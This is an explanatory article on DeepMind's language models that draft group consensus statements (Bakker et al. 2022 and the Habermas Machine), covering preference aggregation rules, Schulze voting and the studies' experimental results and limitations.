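# Language models that write consensus statements: Bakker et al. (2022) and the Habermas Machine

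## The task, and the rules for combining people's preferences

Consensus-writing language models read the opinions of people who disagree and draft a short statement that the whole group might endorse. Researchers at Google DeepMind have built two. In both, a handful of people living in the United Kingdom each type a paragraph about a question of British politics, such as whether to tax sugary drinks or lower the voting age to 16. The participants do not talk to one another. The model drafts a statement from their paragraphs, and they rate how far they agree with it. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes the first system. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) presents its successor, the Habermas Machine, named after Jürgen Habermas,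 the theorist who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree.

One example from the 2022 study concerned whether to lower the speed limit on roads. One participant would reduce only some of the lower limits, such as 30 mph in built-up areas. Another wanted lower limits because of pollution, fuel use and road deaths. A third thought the limits mostly fine and liked the reduced ones near schools. The model wrote that current limits are appropriate, that they need stricter enforcement near schools, and that people need more education about how fast driving affects fuel efficiency and pollution. This statement includes the second participant's concerns about pollution and fuel use but not the lower limits they wanted. Whether this is a good outcome depends on how much one person's disappointment should weigh against two people's satisfaction, which anyone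 who builds such a system has to decide.

### One typical user

The usual way of training a language model on human judgments doesn't address how to combine different people's preferences. Raters compare outputs, a second network called a reward model learns to predict which output a rater will prefer, and developers adjust the language model until its outputs score well. Bakker and colleagues object that this treats preferences as homogeneous and static, as if all the ratings came from a single "generic" user. They find the assumption reasonable for a task like summarizing an article, where the facts in the article settle most disputes, but it fails when raters disagree because they hold different values.

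Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer a statement in favor of higher taxes on the rich and 40 prefer a statement against. A reward model with no information about the raters can at best predict that the first statement has a 60% chance of winning a comparison between the two. It would predict the same if all 100 raters were undecided and leaned slightly towards the first statement, so its score cannot distinguish a divided public from one with a weak shared preference. A language model trained to maximize that score drifts towards what the 60 want, although nobody decided that the majority should prevail.

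Bakker and colleagues instead predict each person's reaction separately, using that person's own words, and combine the predictions with a rule they choose openly.

### Draft, score, select

Both systems choose a consensus statement in the same three steps. First, a language model takes the question and everyone's opinions as its prompt and drafts sixteen candidates. Next, a personal reward model takes the question, one participant's opinion and one candidate, and returns a score for that participant's predicted agreement. Five participants and sixteen candidates require eighty predictions. Finally, an aggregation function, a rule for turning several people's predicted preferences into one choice, selects the candidate to show the participants.

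The drafting model was Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The researchers trained it further on example group statements that earlier participants had rated as well written, a method called supervised fine-tuning. In the 2022 study, they did not also filter these examples by ratings of agreement, because they wanted the drafts to express a range of stances so that later steps could choose among them.

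Bakker and colleagues generate many drafts and pick one, rather than training the drafting model directly to maximize predicted agreement. They chose this partly because other researchers had found that it works as well or better, and partly because it keeps the aggregation function outside the trained networks, so changing the rule requires no retraining. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe the arrangement as a simulated election in which the drafting model supplies the candidates, the reward model fills in the ballots, and the aggregation function counts them. They acknowledge that a fair count does little for a participant who would not support any of the drafts.

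### Training the personal reward model

The reward model has to predict, from a paragraph of opinion, how its writer would react to statements that the writer has never read. Both teams trained it on pairs of statements. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, and the loss that Bakker and colleagues used on their pairs comes to the same thing. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of statements a and b for one person, the chance that this person prefers a is

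P(a over b) = exp(r(a)) / [exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))]

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. For each pair, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigned to the person's actual choice, and training slightly adjusts the network's parameters to reduce it. If the formula gave a statement 88%, the penalty is 0.13 when the person chose that statement and 2.13 when they chose the other one.

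In 2022 the pairs came from ratings. Each participant in the training sessions rated six candidates for agreement on a seven-point scale, which yields up to fifteen pairs. Bakker and colleagues discarded pairs whose ratings lay within a point of each other, along with the ratings of people who contradicted themselves when they saw the same statements again. They kept 10,434 pairs over two rounds of collection. Some of the six candidates had been drafted without the rater's own opinion, and the rater was not told. In 2024 the participants ranked the statements, and the researchers converted the rankings into pairs.

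The formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same person, so adding six to every score the model gives one participant changes none of its predictions about that participant's choices. The training data therefore show which of two statements a person prefers, and how predictably, but they do not fix the level of one person's scores relative to another's, which matters when the scores are added together.

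### Combining scores

The 2022 system used social welfare functions, which economists devised to turn a list of individual utilities into one number for the group. Bakker and colleagues drew theirs from a single family, which contains every welfare function that satisfies six standard axioms:

W = [(1/n) Σ u_i^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α))

Here n is the number of people, u_i is the predicted agreement of person i, and α sets the aversion to inequality. When α = 0, W is the ordinary mean, or utilitarian rule. When α = 1, the exponent would require division by zero, so W is defined as its limit as α approaches 1. That limit is the geometric mean, or Nash rule, which multiplies the n utilities together and takes the nth root. As α grows towards infinity, W approaches the lowest utility in the group. This is the Rawlsian rule, named after the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for judging arrangements by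 how they leave the worst-off person.

In an invented example, four people would give one statement agreement ratings of 7, 7, 7 and 2, and would all give a second statement a 5.

| Rule | Ratings 7, 7, 7, 2 | Ratings 5, 5, 5, 5 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian (α = 0) | 5.75 | 5 | First |
| Nash (α = 1) | about 5.12 | 5 | First |
| Rawlsian (α → ∞) | 2 | 5 | Second |

Of the three named rules, only the Rawlsian one, where α is infinite, picks the statement that nobody minds. But the two statements score equally near α = 1.15, and by α = 2 the first statement's score has fallen to about 4.3. In a case like this, a designer who wants to protect a lone dissenter needs only slightly more inequality aversion than the Nash rule has.

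Bakker and colleagues varied α while collecting training data so that the system would work across the range. They used the utilitarian rule for their main results, and found no reliable difference between the three rules when they compared them on real groups.

### Combining rankings

The Habermas Machine keeps the reward model but uses its scores differently. For each participant, it ranks the sixteen candidates from highest to lowest score and discards the scores. It then combines the rankings using the Schulze method, a ranked voting rule that Markus Schulze proposed in 1997. In *The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018, since updated), Schulze reports that more than 200 organizations, including the Debian software project, use the method as of October 2026.

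The method starts by comparing the options two at a time. If one option beats every other, it wins, and there is nothing more to do. The difficulty is that majorities can run in a circle. Imagine nine voters and three statements:

- 3 voters rank A first, then B, then C
- 4 voters rank B first, then C, then A
- 2 voters rank C first, then A, then B

Statement A beats B by 5 votes to 4, B beats C by 7 to 2, and C beats A by 6 to 3. Whichever statement one picks, a majority prefers another.

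The Schulze method resolves this cycle by counting indirect victories. B loses to A head to head, but B beats C and C beats A, which makes a path from B to A. A path's strength is the number of votes behind its weakest link. The links in this path have 7 and 6 votes, so its strength is 6. The strongest path from A to B is A's direct win, with strength 5, so the method ranks B above A.

| Pair | Strongest path one way | Strongest path back |
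|---|---|---|
| B and A | B → C → A: 6 | A → B: 5 |
| B and C | B → C: 7 | C → A → B: 5 |
| C and A | C → A: 6 | A → B → C: 5 |

B wins because it has the stronger path against both rivals. The method in effect overrides the majority preferring A to B, which is the narrowest of the three majorities.

Schulze's method is one sensible way to break a circle. Another is a maximal lottery, a voting rule that chooses at random, with the odds set so that no single option would beat the lottery on average, counting each win or loss by its margin. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proposes replacing the standard training on human feedback with a method based on this rule. For the nine voters above, the odds are five in nine for A, three in nine for B and one in nine for C, so the lottery favors A, while Schulze's method elects B from the same ballots.

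### Near-duplicate drafts

Moving from scores to rankings introduces a new problem. A welfare function scores each statement separately, so adding a copy of a statement doesn't change the original's score. In a vote, however, a statement's result can depend on the other candidates. Suppose five out of nine people favor some version of statement X and four favor Y. If the model drafts X twice in slightly different words, and each person votes only for a favorite, the five may split 3 to 2, letting Y win with four votes.

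A language model that drafts sixteen times from the same opinions will produce many near-copies. According to the 2026 paper by Tessler and colleagues, the Habermas Machine had no special mechanism for making its drafts diverse, beyond a check against exact repeats. Its designers therefore wanted a rule that is independent of clones. Clones are a group of options that every voter ranks next to each other, with no other option in between. Under such a rule, adding or removing a clone doesn't change the chances of winning for options outside the group.

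Not every rule that compares options in pairs has the property. Schulze presents his method as a small modification of an older one, MinMax, which elects the option whose worst defeat is mildest. The two agree almost 99% of the time in simulations he cites, but MinMax can fail badly with clones. In the nine-voter example, B's worst defeat is the 5 to 4 loss to A, and MinMax also elects B. Suppose three near-identical drafts replace B, and the voters' preferences over their wording form a cycle, so that each draft loses to another by 6 to 3. Every version of B now has a defeat as heavy as A's loss to C, and MinMax leaves A tied for first place. Under Schulze's method, each version still has a path of strength 6 to A, while A's path back has strength 5, and one of the versions wins.

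The guarantee holds exactly only for exact clones. If two drafts differ by a clause, someone may rank a third statement between them, and then the theorem no longer applies. The guarantee also doesn't make the drafts more varied. If all sixteen lean the same way, the method will pick the best of those.

### Why the authors moved from scores to rankings

Bakker and colleagues assumed "for simplicity" that the preferences in their welfare functions were "cardinal and comparable between participants," meaning that the size of a score carries information and that one person's 6 equals another's. In 2026 Tessler and colleagues, several of whom had also written the earlier paper, called it questionable to weigh the strength of one person's preference directly against another's.

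The reward model learns to predict each person's choices, which depend only on the gap between that person's scores. In the invented group of four, adding six to both of the fourth person's scores therefore changes none of the model's predictions. The first statement now has scores of 7, 7, 7 and 8, and the second has 5, 5, 5 and 11, so the Rawlsian rule switches from the second statement to the first. The utilitarian rule's choice stays the same because both means rise equally, but that rule has a different problem. In a Bradley-Terry model, people whose choices are easy to predict have wider gaps between their scores, so they influence the mean more, whether or not they care more. In practice one network scores everybody and may well learn sensible levels, but nothing in the training requires it to.

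The other complaint in the 2026 paper is that scores may reward exaggeration. Suppose three people honestly rate one statement 6, 6 and 3 and another 5, 5 and 4. The first has the higher mean, 5 against about 4.7. If the third person instead reports 1 and 7, the means become about 4.3 and 5.7, and the second statement wins. On a ranked ballot, the most that person can do for the second statement is rank it above the first, which is also their honest ranking.

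Rankings don't record how strongly people prefer one statement to another. In the earlier example, three of the four people prefer the statement rated 7, 7, 7 and 2 to the one that everybody rates 5. With only two options, the Schulze method is majority rule, so the first statement wins 3 to 1. It would win by the same count if the fourth person rated it 4 or 1, so any protection that a high α gave to an unhappy minority is lost. Tessler and colleagues point out that a designer could choose an aggregation rule that amplifies minorities, but such a rule would have to use only the order of people's preferences.

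Voters can also gain by misreporting their rankings. In the nine-voter example, B wins. If the two voters who rank C first and B last pretended to prefer A to C, A would beat both B and C by 5 to 4 and win, which they prefer to a win for B. A classic theorem by Gibbard and Satterthwaite shows that any reasonable voting rule with three or more options can be manipulated in this way, but rules differ in how hard the opportunities are to find. In 2012 Parkes and Xia, in *A Complexity-of-Strategic-Behavior Comparison between Schulze’s Rule and Ranked Pairs*, proved that a single voter who knows the other ballots can quickly compute whether a false vote would make a given option win under Schulze's method. They classed the same problem as computationally hard for ranked pairs, a rival rule with much the same virtues, and suggested ranked pairs for practical use. They conceded that this hardness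 is a worst-case result and that manipulation is usually easy under either rule. David Parkes later became a co-author of the Habermas Machine paper, which nevertheless uses Schulze's method. In its simulated election the reward model fills in the ballots, so participants could cheat only through the wording of their opinions, and Tessler and colleagues leave open how well that would work.

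## The 2022 study: Bakker et al.

### Questions and groups

Bakker and colleagues started with 152 debate questions about British politics, such as whether to ban short-haul flights within the UK or stop MPs from having second jobs, and had Chinchilla write more in the same style. After filtering, 2,922 questions remained. The researchers grouped them by topic and reserved 302 questions on 14 topics to test whether the system could handle subjects it had not been trained on.

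The experiments involved 3,211 people in 746 groups, mostly of four or five. For each question, participants first rated a position statement, which restated the question as a claim ("The government should increase taxes on the rich"), on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree." They then wrote their own opinions, read the statements that the models had drafted, and rated each one for agreement and for quality, also on seven-point scales.

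The ratings of the position statements show how much the groups disagreed initially. Only about 5% of the ratings were neutral, but members of a group often had the same view. Bakker and colleagues call a question divisive if the group discussing it had at least one person on each side. In the tests on familiar topics, 50.6% of the questions that groups discussed were divisive, compared with 37.1% on the reserved topics. In the remaining cases, everyone with a view already leaned the same way, which makes a consensus much easier to write.

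### Why the two ratings train different models

The researchers collected data in two rounds. In the first, they used Chinchilla with only a prompt. The prompt described a citizens' jury, listed the question and the opinions, and stopped just before the consensus view the jury had supposedly reached, so that the model would write it. The researchers trained new models on the ratings from this round and used them in the second. They then trained the final versions on the data from both rounds.

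The drafting model learned from the quality ratings and the reward model from the agreement ratings. Readers with opposing views can often agree on whether a paragraph is clear and well argued, but whether they agree with what it says depends on their own views. A drafting model trained on the statements that people agreed with would learn the positions that were popular in the training sessions and repeat them in statements for other groups.

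The reward model is a second copy of Chinchilla with an extra layer that outputs a score. The researchers stopped training it before using every pair of statements. The same statement appears in many pairs, so the model had already been trained on most statements several times and was starting to overfit, or fit the training examples too closely to do well on new ones. On the test questions, it predicted people's preferences better than six simple methods, including always choosing the longer statement or the one that shared the most words with the person's opinion. The second round of data improved its accuracy by only about 1%.

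### Results against the baselines

In the full system, the fine-tuned model writes sixteen drafts and a utilitarian rule selects one. Bakker and colleagues compared this system with three simpler versions. The zero-shot version is Chinchilla with only the jury prompt. The few-shot version adds worked examples to the prompt. The third version uses the fine-tuned model without the selection step.

A statement wins a comparison when the group's mean agreement with it is higher, and the researchers leave out ties. In an experiment with 224 people, the full system won 82.0% of comparisons with the zero-shot version and 79.9% with the few-shot version. Its win rate was somewhat lower in the main experiments, and the paper's abstract reports it as more than 70%.

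The 2022 study used Chinchilla, which had been trained to continue text but not to follow instructions, so it performed poorly with a prompt alone. When asked about subsidizing house prices, the zero-shot version wrote two short sentences rejecting the idea, although most of the group had supported it. A current chatbot would be a much stronger baseline, and Tessler and colleagues wrote in 2026 that one could build a mediator of this kind entirely from prompted chatbots. The 80% figure shows how much the training improved Chinchilla, but we can't infer from it whether such training is still worthwhile.

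The same experiment included a version of the system with 1.4 billion parameters, a fiftieth the size of the large one. The large system beat it only 59.4% of the time, and the small one won about three quarters of its comparisons with the large prompted models. But the researchers trained the small model on data they had collected with the large one, so the result does not show that a small model would have been enough by itself.

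The selection step contributed much less to the ratings than the training did. Bakker and colleagues estimated the effect of selection with a regression on individual agreement ratings, allowing for differences between participants and between questions. On familiar topics, choosing among sixteen drafts had an effect of β = 0.12 (p = 0.011) compared with the fine-tuned model alone. This multiplies the odds of a higher rating by about 1.13, which would raise a 50% chance of at least agreeing with a statement to 53%. On the reserved topics, the effect was larger (β = 0.26) and would raise a 50% chance to about 56%.

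Selection looks more important when the measure is how many group members agree with a statement. For the divisive questions, Bakker and colleagues counted how often a statement split the group less than the position statement had, and how often it had unanimous support (everyone at least "somewhat agreed").

| Version | Less divisive than the position statement | Unanimous support |
|---|---|---|
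| Full system | 65.6% | 40.8% |
| Fine-tuned, no selection | 58.8% | 31.9% |
| Few-shot | 53.1% | 31.6% |
| Zero-shot | 54.6% | 33.8% |

Fine-tuning alone did not make unanimous agreement more common. The whole gain of seven to nine percentage points came with the selection step, though the confidence intervals overlap slightly (35.4% to 46.2% for the full system, 26.8% to 36.9% without selection). Even a crudely prompted model wrote a statement everyone could accept a third of the time on questions that had divided the group, which suggests that "somewhat agree" is not a very demanding standard.

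Bakker and colleagues also found that the best model statement beat the best-liked human opinion in about 65% of comparisons. But the people who wrote those opinions were only giving their own views and had no reason to accommodate anyone else. A fairer test would use human writers who are trying to find a consensus, as the 2024 study did.

### Leaving people out

A fluent model could get good ratings while making little use of the group's opinions. For example, it might write a moderate statement about speed limits that most British people would accept, whatever the participants had said. To test for this, Bakker and colleagues generated some statements from only part of a group's opinions and had the whole group rate them, without telling anyone that opinions had been left out.

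Participants whose opinions were left out agreed less with the statements, by 0.47 points on the seven-point scale (95% confidence interval roughly 0.2 to 0.7). The statements therefore depend on the opinions that go into them. The excluded participants' ratings of quality barely changed, so they weren't simply judging the statements to be badly written. The different effects on agreement and quality also fit the decision to train the two models on different ratings.

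Half a point is still a modest difference, perhaps because so many groups mostly agreed already. If five people all want to ban single-use plastics, a statement written from four of their opinions will probably suit the fifth. The average could therefore understate the effect of exclusion where it matters most, on someone whose view nobody else in the group shares.

### Three welfare functions with the same result

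All the results above used the utilitarian rule. To compare it with the Nash and Rawlsian rules, Bakker and colleagues had groups rate the statements that each rule selected, then calculated the mean, product and minimum of those real ratings. If the choice of rule matters, each rule should do best on its own measure, so the statements selected by the Rawlsian rule should have the highest minimum rating.

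None of the three rules showed the expected advantage. Only one of the nine comparisons (three pairs of rules on three measures) differed clearly from chance. In that one, the utilitarian statements had a higher minimum than the Rawlsian ones, the opposite of what was expected. This may be a fluke, because if nine independent comparisons are each tested at the 95% level, there is a 37% chance that at least one will look significant even when there are no real differences.

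The paper's example about whether to ban smoking in the home shows how easily the rules can coincide. Participants 1, 2 and 4 opposed a ban, because it would be impossible to police or because the home is private. Participant 3 wanted to ban smoking everywhere to relieve the health service. The full system wrote that smoking should be banned in public places but not in the home. The version without selection wrote that it should be banned in homes with children, the few-shot version wrote that it should be banned completely in the home, and the zero-shot version wrote that it should not be banned there.

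| Version | Ratings by participants 1 to 4 | Mean | Geometric mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 5, 7, 3, 7 | 5.5 | 5.21 | 3 |
| Fine-tuned, no selection | 4, 6, 2, 4 | 4.0 | 3.72 | 2 |
| Few-shot | 2, 3, 6, 3 | 3.5 | 3.22 | 2 |
| Zero-shot | 3, 3, 5, 3 | 3.5 | 3.41 | 3 |

The statements come from four different systems, so no rule was needed to choose between them. The utilitarian and Nash rules would have selected the full system's statement. Under the Rawlsian rule, that statement ties with the zero-shot statement but wins on the second-lowest rating, 5 to 3. Participant 3 still "somewhat disagrees" with it, but none of the four statements has a minimum rating above 3, so even a rule designed to protect the least satisfied person can't do better.

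The zero-shot ratings are odd. Three people who opposed a ban somewhat disagreed with a statement opposing it, and the one supporter of a ban somewhat agreed with the statement. Perhaps they were reacting to the wording, which described what a jury had thought. Either way, a single rating is an unreliable guide to where someone stands, and the Rawlsian measure depends on one.

Bakker and colleagues suggest that the null result arises partly because the utilitarian rule already helps the least satisfied. This is plausible on a seven-point scale. Someone at 6 can rise by only one point, while someone at 2 can rise by five, so winning over a dissenter is often the best way to raise the mean.

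The rules also agree more often than their philosophical reputations suggest. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, enumerated 19,657 cases in which three equal groups choose among three proposals, each worth 1, 51 or 101 to each group. The sum and the Nash product favored different proposals in 162 of them, or 0.8%. When the values could lie anywhere between 1 and 101, they differed in about 17% of cases. Neither percentage applies directly to a choice among sixteen drafts, which offers more room for disagreement than a choice among three. When the rules did conflict, survey participants strongly preferred the Nash choice as a compromise.

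The Nash rule multiplies scores, which makes sense only if they are positive. A reward model trained on pairs has no natural zero, so its scores may need shifting upward first, and the size of the shift can change the winner. Suppose two people score one draft 1 and 9, and another 4 and 5. The products are 9 and 20, so the second draft wins. Adding 20 to every score changes the products to 609 and 600, so the first draft wins, as it would under the utilitarian rule. With a large enough shift, the Nash rule always picks the same draft as the utilitarian rule unless the sums are tied.

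The Rawlsian result is harder to explain, since that rule should differ from the mean more often. But the two can differ only if the model drafts statements that please and offend different people, and it may not have. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), responses sampled from one model tend to cluster around a few answers and differ mainly in phrasing. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) measured this in 42 more recent models. Twenty responses to the same prompt had an average similarity of 0.82, and rewording the prompt lowered it only to 0.78.

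The drafts may also share a bias. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had language models summarize 1,000 opinions at a time on tariffs and on how AI is changing people's lives. Every model was worse at representing people who considered their own view a minority one. The samples were large and American, and the task was summarizing, but if drafts for a group of five have the same bias, the Rawlsian rule can only select among statements that favor the majority.

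Yet selection did raise agreement, so the sixteen drafts can't have been interchangeable. An experiment by Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, also suggests that drafts can differ in how they treat the least satisfied person. They prompted a language model with each participant's opinion and used it to measure how unexpected a statement's wording was. The statement's score was the highest result in the group, so lower scores were better. The average score was 18.6 with a single draft and 6.9 with the best of twenty. When a model that had not written the drafts did the measuring, the average still fell from 11.9 to 7.3. However, no human rated these statements, and when Blair and Larson compared a similar measure with the ratings of 42 people, they found the correlation "still somewhat low."

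That points to a different weakness, the prediction of people's reactions. Suppose the reward model's prediction for each of five people is typically off by one point, and the errors are independent. The errors partly cancel in the mean, which is typically off by about 0.45. The minimum keeps most of the error, because it depends on whichever prediction happens to be lowest. A Rawlsian rule applied to noisy predictions may therefore protect the wrong person, and the utilitarian rule could serve the real dissenter better. This would explain the one reversed result, if that result wasn't due to chance.

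Bakker and colleagues' account of the experiment doesn't give its sample size or say how often the three rules selected different statements from the same drafts. The second figure would help explain the null result. If the rules nearly always picked the same statement, the cause lies in the drafts or the arithmetic. If they often picked different statements and the groups still rated them alike, the predictions are more likely to be the cause. Without that figure, the result doesn't show that the rules are equivalent in general, and a small experiment could have missed a modest difference. But the result does weaken one of the system's selling points, which is that a designer can choose how much weight to give the least satisfied member of a group, because the study found no sign that this choice made any difference to that member.

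### A copied opinion, and the authors' own reservations

The full system clearly fails in one of the paper's examples, in which five people discussed whether the government should subsidize house prices. The fourth participant rejected any interference in the market. The other four supported subsidies in some form, several with conditions such as being in work. The system's statement opens with a sentence in favor of subsidies and then repeats the third participant's opinion almost word for word, including "I wouldn't want this to be seen as a handout to the idle." It omits the fourth participant's objection and the first participant's concern that the health service might need the money more.

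Bakker and colleagues chose this example at random from the divisive questions in the 224-person experiment, so they didn't pick it for being bad, but one example can't show how common the problem is. The copying could have happened because the third participant wrote a clear paragraph that most of the group would broadly support. A copy of that paragraph should score well with a reward model that predicts agreement and doesn't penalize copying.

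The small fine-tuned model answered the same question with a proper synthesis, but added that subsidies would reduce the number of empty properties in the UK, which nobody in the group had said. The researchers acknowledge that they did not train their models for factual accuracy. A statement can repeat a participant's mistake or introduce a new one, and participants who like its conclusion may not notice. Bakker and colleagues tested only small groups in the UK, and they caution that the results may not carry over to larger groups or other countries.

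They also worry that someone could falsely present a statement as a group's unanimous view. On divisive questions, the full system fell short of unanimous support in 59% of rounds. The house-price statement begins with "We believe," although one person in the group had answered the question with "No."

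## The 2024 study: the Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine lets participants explain what is wrong with a group statement, then writes a new one. In the 2022 study, participants who disliked a statement could only give it a low rating. Tessler and colleagues ran the 2024 study with 5,734 people in the UK. They compared the system with human mediators and with simpler versions of itself, and measured whether people changed their minds.

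### One round

A round deals with one question and takes about fifteen minutes. Groups usually have five members, sometimes three or four. Each participant rates the position statement and then privately writes an opinion of three to ten sentences. The machine drafts sixteen candidate statements from these opinions and keeps the winner of its simulated Schulze election. As Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, it does this four times, so the group sees four statements. The participants rank the four, and a Schulze count of these rankings picks the initial group statement.

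Participants then write critiques of that statement, again in private. The machine uses the question, the opinions, the winning statement and the critiques to produce revised statements in the same way. Participants rank these, then choose between the initial winner and the revised winner. They also rate the position statement again, which shows whether their views have changed.

The procedure is a form of caucus mediation, in which the mediator deals with each party separately. People may write more frankly when nobody in the group can judge them for it, but Tessler and colleagues accept in their 2026 paper that the arrangement does little to build trust or empathy. Political theorists have objected to the name "Habermas Machine" because Habermas had in mind people who give their reasons to each other.

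The questions, again written by a language model, included whether to privatize the National Health Service. Palomo Hernández points out in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025) that the researchers removed questions likely to provoke offensive comments. The results therefore cover ordinary political disagreements better than the most bitter ones.

### What changed since 2022

Besides moving from scores to rankings, the researchers shrank the reward model from 70 billion parameters to 1.4 billion. The drafting model was still Chinchilla, but they now trained it to take critiques as input.

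The researchers trained both models on data from 2,110 people recruited through an online research platform. People over 65 were underrepresented. *Habermas Machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong that draws on the study's supplement, describes three rounds of fine-tuning for the drafting model. Each round used new participants and about 5,000 examples, and the researchers kept only statements with an average quality rating above 5 out of 7. One drafting model learned to write both the initial and the revised statements. The reward model learned from participants' rankings of four statements, and each ranking yields six pairwise comparisons.

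### Which parts of the system matter

The 2024 study also included ablations, tests that remove a part of the system to see how much worse it gets. According to the 2026 paper by Tessler and colleagues, the simulated election contributed most to producing statements that groups endorsed. In 2022, by contrast, fine-tuning the drafting model raised the ratings more than choosing among its drafts did.

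The two results may not conflict. Bakker and colleagues did not test selection on drafts from a model that was only prompted, so they could not tell how well selection would work without fine-tuning. The measures also differ. If everyone in a group slightly prefers one statement to another, both may still get a 5 on a seven-point scale, but a ranking will always place the preferred one higher.

In one session described in the supplement, five people discussed whether voting should be compulsory and ranked statements that the researchers had produced in four ways. The full system won the first vote, but the fine-tuned model without the simulated election won the second. By then all the statements differed from the earlier winner only in details, so the simulated election could add little.

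The supplement also compares the reward model with Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was among Google's strongest models in 2024. The researchers gave Gemini the question and a participant's opinion and had it rank the candidates, without training it for the task. Gemini predicted both individual rankings and election winners better than chance, but significantly worse than the much smaller reward model, which has 1.4 billion parameters. Tessler and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the reward model's training on real people's preferences. Google has since replaced Gemini 1.5 Pro several times, so the comparison is little evidence of how well a current model would predict the rankings.

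### Against human mediators

In the experiment with human mediators, 75 groups compared a statement from the machine with one a mediator had written from the same opinions. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry formula, that is a lead of only about a quarter of a point.

The mediators came from the same pool as the participants. Tessler and colleagues trained them for the task and paid them bonuses for good work, although the LessWrong explainer calls them untrained. They were not professionals and had no critique round, whereas a professional mediator would normally ask questions, test a draft on the parties and revise it. They also wrote shorter texts than the machine, so participants may have preferred the machine's statements partly because they were longer. The experiment shows that the machine writes a slightly more popular first statement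 than a briefly trained layperson, and in seconds rather than minutes.

The evidence that the machine's statements are fairer than the human ones is mixed. Tessler and colleagues write in the abstract that participants rated them as more informative, clear and unbiased, and the paper's longer summary adds that outside judges rated them higher for perceived fairness. But in the main text, they report no significant difference in whether the statements summarized the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics* similarly reports that the machine's statements were clearer and presented the majority position better, but did not differ significantly from the human ones in including the minority position.

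These two questions are closer to what people want from a fair mediator than a general impression of fairness is. A reader can find a statement impartial because its tone is even, without knowing whose opinion it left out. On this evidence, the machine writes better than the mediators did but represents dissenters no better than they did.

### The effect of critiques

When participants chose between the initial winner and the revised winner, they preferred the revised statement in 64% to 68% of cases, depending on the experiment. They might have preferred it because they had put more work into it, or because they expected a second version to be better. Tessler and colleagues therefore ran a control in which the machine revised the statement without receiving the critiques. Using the critiques still gave an advantage, so their content must have improved the statements.

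This preference is stronger than the 56% preference for the machine over the human mediators, though the two percentages come from different comparisons. The study did not test human mediators who also receive critiques and revise their statements. They might improve as much as the machine did, so we can't tell whether the full two-stage machine would beat them.

### Whether people changed their minds

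Tessler and colleagues measured division using group agreement, the difference between the percentages of a group on each side of the position statement. A group of five has a group agreement of 20 percentage points if it splits 3 to 2, 60 if it splits 4 to 1, and 100 if it is unanimous. Group agreement rose by about 8 points on average over a round.

When one person in a group of five switches from the smaller side to the larger, group agreement rises by 40 points. An average rise of 8 points is therefore equivalent to a net one such switch every five rounds, or one participant in 25. Tessler described the shifts as small but significant in a February 2025 talk, according to The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025).

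The effect looks larger when measured by unanimity. In one cohort, the share of rounds in which everyone was on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. If each additional unanimous group of five had started with one dissenter, those switches alone would raise average group agreement by about 6 points. Much of the convergence may therefore have come from lone dissenters joining the other four. Some may have been persuaded, and others may have felt outnumbered. In surveys afterwards, participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view, which is evidence against the second explanation, but people don't always notice or admit to such pressure.

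Reading other people's opinions was not enough to produce the change, since group agreement did not rise in a control condition where participants read what the other members had written without any mediation. But this control left out several parts of the process, including the group statement, the ranking and the critiques, and any of them could have made the difference. Participants may also have wanted to give final answers that fit the statement they had just helped to choose.

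A reasonable statement of the group's view seems to help the group converge, whether the machine or a person writes it. In the experiment with human mediators, groups converged by a similar amount in the rounds that the human's statement won. These rounds were not a random sample, since human mediators may have won more often on easier questions, but the result gives no reason to think that the machine is better at changing minds.

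### How much weight the minority gets

Group agreement says nothing about whose opinions went into the statement. To estimate this, Tessler and colleagues used text embeddings, which represent a text as a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They ran a regression that approximates the embedding of the winning statement as a mixture of the embeddings of the members' opinions:

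statement ≈ w₁ × opinion₁ + w₂ × opinion₂ + … + wₙ × opinionₙ

Each w is the weight of one opinion in the mixture. The researchers split each group into a majority and a minority by members' initial ratings of the position statement, then compared the minority's weight with its share of the members. In the initial statements, the minority's weight was 0.29, equal to its share. After the critiques, it rose to 0.36, above its share. This could be because people who dislike a statement have more to say about it, while those who like it may write only that it is fine.

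A separate analysis measured how embeddings differ between a claim and its opposite, such as "Voting should be compulsory" and "Voting should not be compulsory." Along the direction of this difference, group statements usually fell between the opinions they were based on.

Yet participants' views moved on balance toward the majority. This follows almost directly from the rise in group agreement. In a group split 4 to 1, agreement rises if the one joins the four. Movement toward the minority lowers agreement unless enough people switch to make the minority the majority.

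It may still seem odd that people shifted toward the majority when the revised statement gave the minority extra weight. Suppose the weight were a position on the issue, with the majority at 0, the minority at 100 and the revised statement at 36. If everyone moved a tenth of the way toward the statement, each minority member would move 6.4 points and each majority member 3.6. The group's average would still move slightly toward the minority, from 29 to 29.7, because the majority is larger.

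The two findings are compatible because the weight describes the content of a text, while the ratings describe which side people take. A statement can discuss the minority's reasons at length and still support the majority's position. In the session on compulsory voting, the first winning statement acknowledged that the policy might have benefits, but mostly opposed it. An embedding would reflect the sympathetic discussion of compulsory voting despite the statement's conclusion. The statement also proposed that the government encourage turnout without coercion, which no participant had suggested. By the end of the session, four of the five participants thought the government should not fine people who don't vote, and the fifth still disagreed.

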